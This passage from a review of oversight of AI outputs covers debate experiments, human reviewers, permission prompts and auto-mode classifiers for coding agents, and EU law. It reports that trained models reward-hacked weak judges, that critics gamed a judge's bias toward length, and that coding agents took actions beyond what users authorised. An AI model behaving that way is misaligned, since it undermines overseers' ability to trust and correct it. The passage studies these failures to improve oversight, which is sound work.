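The first three gains were statistically significant, and the last two differences were not. In the three successful pairs, the critic helped mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. The catch rate rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the false alarm rate stayed about the same.

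The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt, because the judge then did better in consultancy. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable figure. They didn't repeat the logic experiments with the simpler prompt, so the other two gains may also be too high.

One of two proposed conditions for a critic to help is that it must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer. In the two unsuccessful pairs, this advantage was close to zero. It isn't enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, since the debater was better at checking in all five pairs, including the two unsuccessful ones.

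The judge must also check the critic's objection instead of trusting it or merely summarising it. In one failure, a program computed the right result for every n from 1 upwards but failed at n = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge drew up a table that listed special handling for n = 0 and confidently rejected the objection, but reading the code would have shown that the program had no such handling.

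Five pairs of models are too few to establish these conditions as a general rule. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairs, so the experiment can't show whether one would have been enough. The successful pairs were also the most capable, so general ability might explain some of the difference.

The results also call for caution because, in each successful pair, the judge's score with a critic was within 3 points of the critic's own. The debate mostly passed the critic's verdict on to the judge, so an organisation that trusted the critic could get much the same result by using it as an automatic check. The main reason to involve a separate judge is that the critic might be wrong or misleading. The experiment provides little evidence about misleading critics because it let each critic take whichever side it judged correct.

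Later rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases. This helps busy readers, since one critique is shorter than a debate. It also fits the earlier finding that two separate consultants do almost as well as two debaters.

### People as judges

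Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from models. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Each question offered one true and one false statement, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

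One question was about US policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the US banned such flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government supported exploratory research but changed its priorities after concluding the idea wasn't viable. Participants chose a statement and rated their confidence, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy argued for one statement over three rounds, in at most 100 words a turn. One cited Concorde's commercial service, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Participants then chose again. They weren't allowed to look anything up.

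The percentages in the paper imply these counts:

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but 57.6 percent is not far above chance. With 92 people, a 95 percent confidence interval is about 48 to 68 percent, which includes 50.

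The low starting point also makes the gain look larger. Carro and colleagues balanced the sample so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, for instance that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. These participants chose the true statement 20.0 percent of the time before the debate and 44.4 percent afterwards, still less often than if they had guessed at random. The others improved from 61.7 to 70.2 percent.

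The debates seem to have conveyed information about which statement was true, rather than only confusing people into guessing. Guessing would also have raised accuracy, from 41 to about 50 percent, but it would have turned about half of the right answers into wrong ones. Only 4 of the 38 people who started out right switched to a wrong answer.

The comparison with consultancy is less secure because the consultancy group started 10 points higher, and the difference between the two groups afterwards (53 of 92 against 39 of 80) could be due to chance. More worryingly, people who heard only one side became much more confident without becoming more accurate. A physician in that state would probably be less likely to check the label.

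Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate corrects the underlying belief. They showed 89 people a debate and then asked them a different question on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6 percent before the debate and 58.4 percent after it, but the result was not significantly better than chance. A physician who learns from a debate that one dose is wrong may therefore not apply the lesson to the next patient.

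Pooling people's votes worked better than relying on individuals. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. Majority votes were right 62.5 percent of the time. Weighting votes by stated confidence raised this to 65.3 percent, compared with 45.8 percent before the debate. The groups never met, and they included participants from the discussion experiments as well as the debate experiment, so their results can't be compared directly with the 57.6 percent for individuals. Groups in which most people had started with a false belief were right only 44.4 percent of the time.

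Discussing a debate in small groups did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent afterwards. Across the debate and discussion experiments, 61.3 percent of judgments were right after the debate, but this rose to 74.0 percent among people who rated their confidence at 75 or higher. An organisation could use such ratings to decide which cases need another reviewer.

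Results for model judges were mixed. Accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent for GPT-5.2. It fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, though not significantly, and from 72.3 to 47.5 percent for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. Carro and colleagues suggest that many of the facts were probably in the models' training data, which left little room for improvement.

Another of their experiments raises some doubt about the premise that lies are harder to defend. They instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold true or false beliefs and had them discuss the debates in panels of three. A member outnumbered two to one gave up a correct answer 25.8 percent of the time and a wrong answer 17.7 percent of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. Pressure from the majority may explain more of this than the quality of the arguments, and the planted beliefs were artificial.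 Still, a panel of copies of one model looks like a poor safeguard.

### From test questions to real decisions

Much of this research is about reward labels for training, where errors have different consequences than they do in a hospital. Elasky and colleagues worry most about judges that accept wrong answers, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. But a physician who rejects a correct recommendation for a high dose may leave an infection untreated. A critic that suits training could therefore raise too many objections for use in a hospital.

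In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using verdicts from a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model's best accuracy was about 2 points higher. An extra round of debate helped when the judge was even weaker. Rebuttals may therefore be useful in training even if they add nothing when a judge reads a single finished debate.

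The critics in early trials of this method also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, they wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped critics from fully explaining complicated objections. No person read these critiques, so the experiment can't show whether a physician would also favour longer ones. It does show that training a critic to win doesn't necessarily make its critiques informative, and a hospital that buys one should test how often its staff accept false objections.

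Evidence from human judges is less favourable than Carro and colleagues' result alone would suggest. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, raters who read a debate did no better than unaided raters. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 192 people difficult questions and let them talk to GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. People who talked to it were right 69 percent of the time, and those who also read a short argument for each answer were right 73 percent of the time. Both groups did worse than the model they were meant to oversee, which was right 75 percent of the time on its own.

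Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an older experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a chatbot had done better than either the people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and accuracy was highest when they had exchanged none. People may have done better partly because they gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy raises accuracy without anyone evaluating an argument, and it gives no protection once the model is more likely than the person to be right on every question.

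A real decision maker can usually look things up, which should make an objection easier to check but may not be enough. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. All participants could search the web, and half also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Searching does not protect people from accepting wrong answers if they mainly notice what supports the answer they have already seen.

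The two conditions that Elasky and colleagues propose are still a sensible starting point when a person makes the decision. A hospital could compare its pharmacists' verdicts with the critic's on past orders for which it knows the right dose. It could then show pharmacists the critiques, including some false ones, and check whether they open the patient's record and the label before deciding.

For people, however, requiring the critic to be the better judge overall may be too strict. Suppose a pharmacist misses 10 errors in 100 orders, and a mediocre critic points out 4 of them but also raises 12 false objections. If the pharmacist can settle each objection in a minute by looking at the label, 16 minutes of work prevents 4 errors. A critic with poor overall judgment can therefore be useful when its objections are quick to check. Its overall accuracy matters much more when they are hard to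 check, because the pharmacist then has to rely on the critic's judgment.

### Devil's advocates

Unlike a critic that can agree, a devil's advocate argues against every answer it is given, right or wrong. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong, 90 of its objections are to correct answers. The fact that it objects is therefore no evidence of an error, and the value of its objections depends on whether people can tell good ones from bad ones.

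Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, argue that AI systems should nevertheless play this part more often. They cite a study of loan decisions with 306 participants, in which a conversational assistant gave such plausible explanations that people trusted wrong predictions. They suggest that an assistant could present competing explanations, or show which small change in the facts would reverse the result, instead of smoothing over doubts. They offer sample prompts but do not test them.

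*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to pre-decision oversight. Groups decided what to do with an AI system's recommendation while a language model argued the other side. Suh and colleagues report that participants considered the devil's advocate useful for developing appropriate trust in the recommendation. Participants' opinions are weaker evidence than a measured drop in errors, because people can find an objection helpful and still make the wrong decision.

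Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested GPT-4o as a devil's advocate in 12 groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior. The groups chose an employee to promote and a company to work with. After about every eight messages, the model argued against the majority's view. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 and satisfaction with the outcome from 5.31 to 5.89. The rise in reported workload, from 3.93 to 4.12, was not significant.

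Some junior members felt less isolated when the AI also disagreed with the majority. Others questioned whether the effort was worthwhile if the group reached the same decision anyway. One senior member found the objections useful at first but increasingly ignored them, and participants complained about when the objections appeared. The system challenged colleagues' opinions, not an AI's output, and the tasks had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether a devil's advocate helps people reject a bad recommendation.

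Other ways of making people think harder about an AI's advice have clearer drawbacks. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reviews several that reduced over-reliance but took more time or made the experience less pleasant. People particularly disliked receiving the AI's input after they had decided, which is when a critique of their choice would normally arrive. Suh and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

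Staff who find a safeguard irritating may learn to click past it. If a devil's advocate reviewed every routine prescription, it would mostly object to correct doses, and prescribers might ignore it, as they ignored most of the kidney alerts described earlier. A devil's advocate seems more promising for a few expensive or irreversible decisions, where people have time to check an objection and a good reason to want one.

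## The order, pace and authority of human review

Two pharmacists can see the same dose, label and critique and still decide differently. One may have worked out the dose before looking at the model's answer, had ten minutes instead of ten seconds, or been free to hold the order without asking a manager. Organisations set these conditions through their rules for reviewers, which matter most when the model is wrong, because a reviewer without the time or authority to object will let the error through whatever the screen shows.

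### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or opinion one sees. A physician who starts with the model's answer, 2 g of cefepime every 8 hours, may look for reasons to keep it. If the physician first works out the clearance and writes down 2 g every 24 hours, the model's answer is three times the daily dose they chose, so they have a reason to investigate the difference.

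Evidence from radiology suggests that seeing a wrong answer early does harm. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a study of 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists.

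Judging first also leaves a record of what the person would have decided alone, and an organisation needs that record to measure over-reliance. The EDPS suggests collecting first answers for this purpose when the task isn't urgent.

However, answering before seeing the AI's advice only partly protects reviewers from its errors. The physicians who tested CORA all answered first, yet they still gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong.

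*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the two orders. Seventy US physicians diagnosed patients from written case descriptions, using a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group first answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its analysis, and kept or revised their answers. Graders who didn't know where an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the proposed next steps.

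| | Physicians | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 43 | 146 | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 43 | 146 | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 27 | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | none | 30 | 87% |

The 75 percent comes from the second-opinion group's own first answers, and the trial had no separate group that worked without AI throughout. Part of the rise from 75 to 82 percent may therefore come from looking at the case again. The paper's abstract gives 90 percent for the AI alone, which is probably the rounded median of 89.5 percent rather than the average.

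The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. Neither group differed significantly from the AI alone, so the trial did not show complementarity.

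These results don't settle whether judging first protects people from bad advice. The AI was usually better than the physicians, so staying close to its answer would normally have raised their scores. Judging first should help when the AI is wrong, but the trial did not report those cases separately. It does show that advice can still do harm when physicians judge first. After reading the AI's analysis, second-opinion physicians improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases but made them worse in 12. A better test would plant wrong AI answers and randomly assign whether physicians see them before or after making their own judgment.

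The trial also suggested that the physician's answer influenced the AI's, even though the AI had been instructed to disregard it. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group and found that the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of second-opinion cases, where the text it received contained the physician's answer, against 3 percent of first-opinion cases. A second opinion that echoes the first is of little use, and a physician who had made a mistake could take the agreement as confirmation.

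A hospital can avoid this by having the software calculate a dose from the patient's record alone and hide it until the physician has entered one, so that neither answer influences the other. The software would then need to interrupt only when the two doses differ, although the same error in both would go unnoticed.

### Delays, written reasons and answers on request

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the model's answer is one way to slow them down. Software can also make them wait for the answer, show it only on request, or require a written reason. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing because they are meant to make people think about a case before accepting advice on it.

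In the study mentioned earlier, Buçinca and colleagues had people wait for the AI's answer, request it, or make an initial decision without it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, although people gave them low ratings. People who generally enjoy effortful thinking, and who may need the help least, benefited more than others.

Delaying the model's answer gives people time but doesn't direct how they use it, so a pharmacist might answer an email while the dose loads. Providing answers on request helps only if people know when they need help, and someone who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. A written reason is harder to fake, because a sentence such as "clearance 25, so every 24 hours" shows which facts the physician used, and a colleague can check it.

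Many systems require a reason only when a reviewer rejects the AI's output. This can encourage over-reliance, because a reviewer can accept with one click but must write a paragraph to reject. Requiring a short reason in both cases removes the imbalance, though it adds work. The time taken by any such measure grows with volume. A 30-second wait on each of 120 orders takes an hour of a pharmacist's day, so a hospital would do better to reserve the wait for drugs with a narrow safety margin or for patients with failing kidneys.

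Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, tested asking people for written reasons in a task with no single right answer. Twenty-one people adjusted an investment portfolio for an imaginary cautious investor, choosing among 31 funds. One assistant recommended funds directly. The other asked people to write down what they planned to change and why, then inserted its comments into their text.

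The second assistant fitted better into people's own thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, but direct recommendations took less mental effort and gave people more new ideas. Participants were evenly split over which assistant they preferred, so requiring reasons doesn't always make a tool unpopular. It may help that people got something in return for their effort, which a plain delay doesn't offer. The study had 21 participants and no wrong recommendations to catch, so it can't show whether written reasons reduce errors.

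An aviation experiment that Reicherts and colleagues review also suggests that a tool can reduce over-reliance without annoying users more. An AI supplied relevant information throughout the flight and highlighted constraints at nearby airports, rather than only recommending where to divert. Pilots accepted this continuous support better than recommendations and were less likely to rely on it uncritically. They decided faster when they had both. A dosing tool could similarly display the patient's clearance and the label's table while the physician is still choosing a dose, so that less depends on a final check.

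### Authority to refuse

In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that authors often invoke human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. In a hospital, a workable rule would name the pharmacist who can hold an order, list the records they must be able to open, and specify who decides if the physician disagrees.

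Formal authority to change or reject an automated output may have little effect in practice. The EDPS describes a Polish employment service that sorted job seekers into three categories from 2014 to 2019 to decide how much support each received. Advisers had the right to change a person's category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but many worked under targets that rewarded volume and processed the notices without proper review.

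Reviewers may also follow their employer's interests without being told to. In experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI. One AI had safeguards against bias and another did not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests first. Giving reviewers a right to refuse therefore doesn't ensure that they will use it to protect an applicant or a patient.

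Penalties for refusing can be subtle. If a pharmacist holds an order and the model's dose turns out to be correct, the delay is visible and attributed to the pharmacist, whereas a wrong dose that the pharmacist passes is also attributed to the physician and the model. An organisation can reduce this imbalance by judging refusals on the information available at the time and excluding the time they take from productivity targets.

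The EDPS also asks organisations to match review time to the task. Confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or on the kinds of error the AI tended to make. They said they wanted a clear role, a meaningful contribution and information about how the AI reached its grades.

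For serious cases, an organisation can require a second reviewer, a practice known as the four-eyes principle. The second reviewer can confirm or challenge the first reviewer's decision, or the two can judge the case separately so that neither anchors on the other's answer.

Suppose each of two pharmacists misses 20 percent of wrong doses. If their misses are independent, both miss only 4 percent of the errors (0.2 × 0.2). But suppose the second pharmacist sees the first one's signature and, in half of the cases, signs without checking. Then 12 percent of the errors get through:

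0.2 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12

Even separate reviewers may share training and misunderstand the same row of the label, so 4 percent is optimistic. A second reviewer also raises more false alarms. If each pharmacist independently objects to 10 percent of correct doses, 19 percent of correct doses will draw at least one objection. That extra work may be acceptable for a drug that can kill, but it is hard to justify for every prescription.

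### Telling review from a signature

Sign-off means a person has approved an output. Substantive review means the person examined it, could have rejected it, and would probably have done so if it had been wrong. Both look the same in an approval log, so an organisation needs other measurements to tell them apart.

Time spent on a review is the easiest measure to collect. A pharmacist who approves an order in three seconds can't have opened the laboratory results and found the right row of the label. But a long review is weak evidence of careful checking, because the pharmacist may have been on the telephone. A record of which documents the reviewer opened is more informative, although the reviewer may have opened a document without reading it.

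The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change. The EDPS recommends that auditors examine how often people follow a system's recommendations. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the tool's recommendations in 95 percent of cases. Like the high acceptance rate for dosing orders described earlier, this figure warrants investigation but does not prove that the reviewers were careless.

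Review can also be useless when the override rate looks plausible. Suppose 5 percent of the model's doses are wrong. A pharmacist who catches 80 percent of the wrong doses and rejects 1 percent of the correct ones will reject about 5 percent of all doses. A pharmacist who rejects one dose in twenty at random will have about the same override rate but catch only 5 percent of the errors.

Planting errors directly measures how often reviewers catch them. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a bag at unpredictable intervals. The screener learns immediately whether they caught it. The practice tests screeners' attention and helps maintain it.

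A hospital could test the pharmacist by adding orders with wrong doses for invented patients to the queue, as long as software prevented those orders from reaching a ward. The errors would need to resemble the model's real ones, because a pharmacist may easily notice a dose of 200 g but miss a dose taken from the row for healthy kidneys and supported by a genuine quotation. The hospital would also need to include correct test orders, to find out whether the pharmacist had begun to reject everything suspicious.

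Small tests give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. A pharmacist who catches all 20 planted errors could still have a true catch rate of about 86 percent, because a reviewer with that rate has about a 5 percent chance of catching all 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Results pooled across a team are more reliable, and they make it easier to look for faults in the workflow before blaming one person.

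### Permission prompts for coding agents

Software developers now review AI actions in very large numbers, which makes coding agents a useful test of these rules. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the results describe skilled early users more than developers in general. The interviews revealed four kinds of oversight work:

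| Kind of work | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Standing instructions, lists of forbidden actions | Agents don't always follow instructions |
| Planning with the agent | Revising a plan, dividing a task into small parts | Knowing how much detail the agent needs |
| Monitoring in real time | Reading action logs, stopping the agent | The agent's account may not match its actions |
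| Review afterwards | Reading changed code, running tests | Understanding code that someone else wrote |

Planning is pre-decision oversight, and so is reviewing an agent's code before deciding whether to adopt it. The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, possibly because they assigned small tasks that finished quickly. They put more effort into planning, partly to make later review easier.

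The developers discussed reviewing the agent's code afterwards more than any other kind of work. Some said they had only a surface understanding of code they hadn't written. They also felt obliged to reread everything after each correction, in case the agent had changed something else. How carefully developers reviewed depended on the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent work freely on a prototype for a demonstration.

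Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that developers used shortcuts that made review faster but less thorough. Some treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or took passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. These shortcuts fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests are incomplete.

With permission prompts, the developer makes a quicker decision, answering yes or no to each action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally required approval for every command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 percent of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97 percent. Many users also avoided the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions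 started with permission checks switched off.

Most actions are probably safe, so 97 percent approval might be appropriate. To find out, Anthropic used a planted error. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow an action. The published totals imply the following breakdown:

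| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 percent. Blocking every command that either one flagged would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers also got worse with repetition, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

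These figures come from the company, which has a commercial interest in letting its agent run without interruption. The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. The comparison also leaves out how often each side refused safe commands. Still, a catch rate of one in seven for clearly dangerous commands is strong evidence that frequent prompts can lead people to approve commands without properly reviewing them.

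The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual actions. Reviewing a plan involves a single decision about something the developer cares about, at a natural pause in the work, which may explain some of the difference. But people also reject plans because they prefer another design, so the 39 percent rate is weak evidence of how many dangerous plans they catch.

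Anthropic has largely replaced the prompts with "auto mode", in which the classifier checks each action and the agent continues if it passes. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March and to all users in July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans. In an October update, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

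Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit code inside the project without going through the classifier, because these actions change nothing or are easy to reverse. For other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to approve something dangerous. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

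This is a form of deferral, since people see fewer and more doubtful cases. In an early test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. A request to "clean up" some code, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history.

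Evidence from ordinary use also favours auto mode, but less conclusively. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so differences in the users' work or grading errors could explain part of the gap.

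Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on. In the tester experiment, people answered a stream of mostly harmless prompts, so the results don't show that careful human review of these changes is useless. Someone who approves one database deletion a week, with time to inspect it and a colleague to consult, has a much better chance of noticing a mistake.

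### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending, but its duties are not yet in effect. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas that the Act lists, including employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

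Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article specifically requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on what a system produces. How far the measures must go depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

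Warnings were ineffective in the DeepMind fact-checking study, which suggests that awareness alone is a weak safeguard. Training on real failures may work better. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers examples of a system's wrong recommendations and cites research in which direct experience of failures reduced automation bias.

The Act requires a second reviewer only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. For other high-risk systems, Article 14 sets no minimum review time, no required rate of catching errors, and no order in which the reviewer and the system must give their judgments. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,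 training, authority and support.

The EDPS paper is more specific about working conditions, though it is not binding and offers no legal interpretation. It defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves decisions, and lists four conditions from Sterz and colleagues: a way to intervene, the information needed to judge the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. To support these, it recommends that organisations provide stable jobs, enough time for review and protection from reprisals. It also recommends regular outside audits of how heavily reviewers depend on the system and whether they would do better to judge each case before seeing the output.

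## Arguments for placing oversight before the decision

Article 14 and the EDPS's recommendations both assume that people should be able to stop an output before it takes effect. Five arguments support placing oversight there, and each depends on a premise that may be false. A further claim, about who should have the authority to decide, would hold even if oversight did not reduce errors.

### The reviewer knows the case

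Judging one dose for one known patient is easier than training a model to handle every likely patient, so a pharmacist can catch mistakes that training did not prevent.

However, the model also had the case details when it answered. If the physician entered the creatinine result, the model gave the wrong dose despite having the same number as the pharmacist, so it isn't obvious why a second look at the same facts should be more accurate.

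*VeriHarness* (2026) gives three reasons for checking a model's output before the decision, which apply even when the same model produces the answer and checks it. First, several attempts at a task can expose a disagreement, such as a dose of 2 g every 8 hours in one and every 24 hours in another, and the checker then knows where to look. Second, a checker with a finished answer can focus on testing particular claims. Third, it can look up the source for one doubtful claim, which the model could have done while answering but had no reason to. None of this helps if the checker never examines the wrong claim, or if the available evidence can't settle it.

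Models gain little from checking their own work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including sudoku, mathematics and graduate-level science. Self-checking helped least, and more accurate models gained no more from it than less accurate ones. Newer reasoning models may have little to gain because they already check themselves while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of answers from the Qwen3 models, but in 1 to 2 percent of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models.

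Starting a new conversation doesn't help a model check its own work much either. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had a model look for planted errors in code and documents that it had probably written itself. Its F1 score was 28.6 percent in a new session and 27.1 percent in the original one, but the difference was not significant.

The argument is therefore much stronger when the reviewer has information the model lacked, such as news from the ward or a laboratory result the physician never typed in. A reviewer who has only the same text as the model has little advantage beyond a narrower task.

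### The harm has not happened yet

One argument for placing oversight before the decision is that some harms are permanent, so it is better to look for errors before anyone acts on them. A physician who notices a wrong dose before signing the order can correct it in a few seconds, before it harms anyone. Once the patient has received the drug, the hospital may be able to treat a seizure but cannot take back the drug. Shah and colleagues argue similarly that developers cannot wait to observe the most severe harms from AI before deciding how to prevent them. Their suggestions for AI mistakes include "shields" that verify that an action is safe.

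Most outputs are less dangerous than a drug order. Suppose a clinic uses a model to write 100 appointment reminders, and five contain a mistake that takes ten minutes to sort out later. Checking each reminder for one minute would take 100 minutes and save at most 50. Spending the same 100 minutes checking 100 doses would be worthwhile if five could cause seizures. The argument supports checking outputs whose effects are hard or impossible to repair, but it doesn't justify checking everything.

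Waiting can also cause permanent harm. A patient with a severe infection may deteriorate while an order sits in a queue, so the hospital has to weigh the serious risk of waiting against that of acting on an unchecked order. Sometimes it can divide the decision, as with the first dose of cefepime. Deleting a database can't be divided this way, so checking it first means accepting the delay.

Good timing also gives people only an opportunity to prevent harm. The testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment had that opportunity too.

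### A check can outlast the model

A hospital usually can't retrain a commercial model, but it can check the model's doses against the drug's label. The check requires only the output and the patient's record. If the vendor replaces the model, the hospital can keep the same checking software. This gives the hospital some control that doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation.

The weak point is the assumption that a check will work as well on the new model. Lu and colleagues measure a check's benefit by its "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the earlier example, the model got 70 of 100 doses right, and the software accepted 62 answers, 56 of them right:

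56/62 − 70/100 ≈ 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20

The table compares this with two possible results of switching to a model that gets 95 of 100 doses right. The false alarm rate is 20 percent in every case.

| | Catch rate | Right among accepted answers | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, 70% right | 80% | 90% | 20 points |
| New model, 95% right, equally easy errors | 80% | 99% | 4 points |
| New model, 95% right, harder errors | 20% | 95% | 0 points |

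The case in the last row is a real possibility, because the mistakes that remain in a better model may be the ones the software can't detect. The software would then reject 20 percent of the doses without improving the rest.

Model judges can also misgrade new models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself. It also marked down more accurate models, because it rejected their right answers to questions it had got wrong. If a hospital keeps an old judge, that judge may therefore reject correct answers from a better model. Kim and colleagues recommend remeasuring error rates for each combination of model and judge, on questions with known answers.

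A fixed rule taken from the label avoids this problem, because a dose too high for the patient's kidneys is too high whichever model produced it. For other checks, the hospital's most lasting resource may be a collection of past cases with confirmed doses, which it can use to test a new model, the old check and any replacement for either.

### A second layer with different faults

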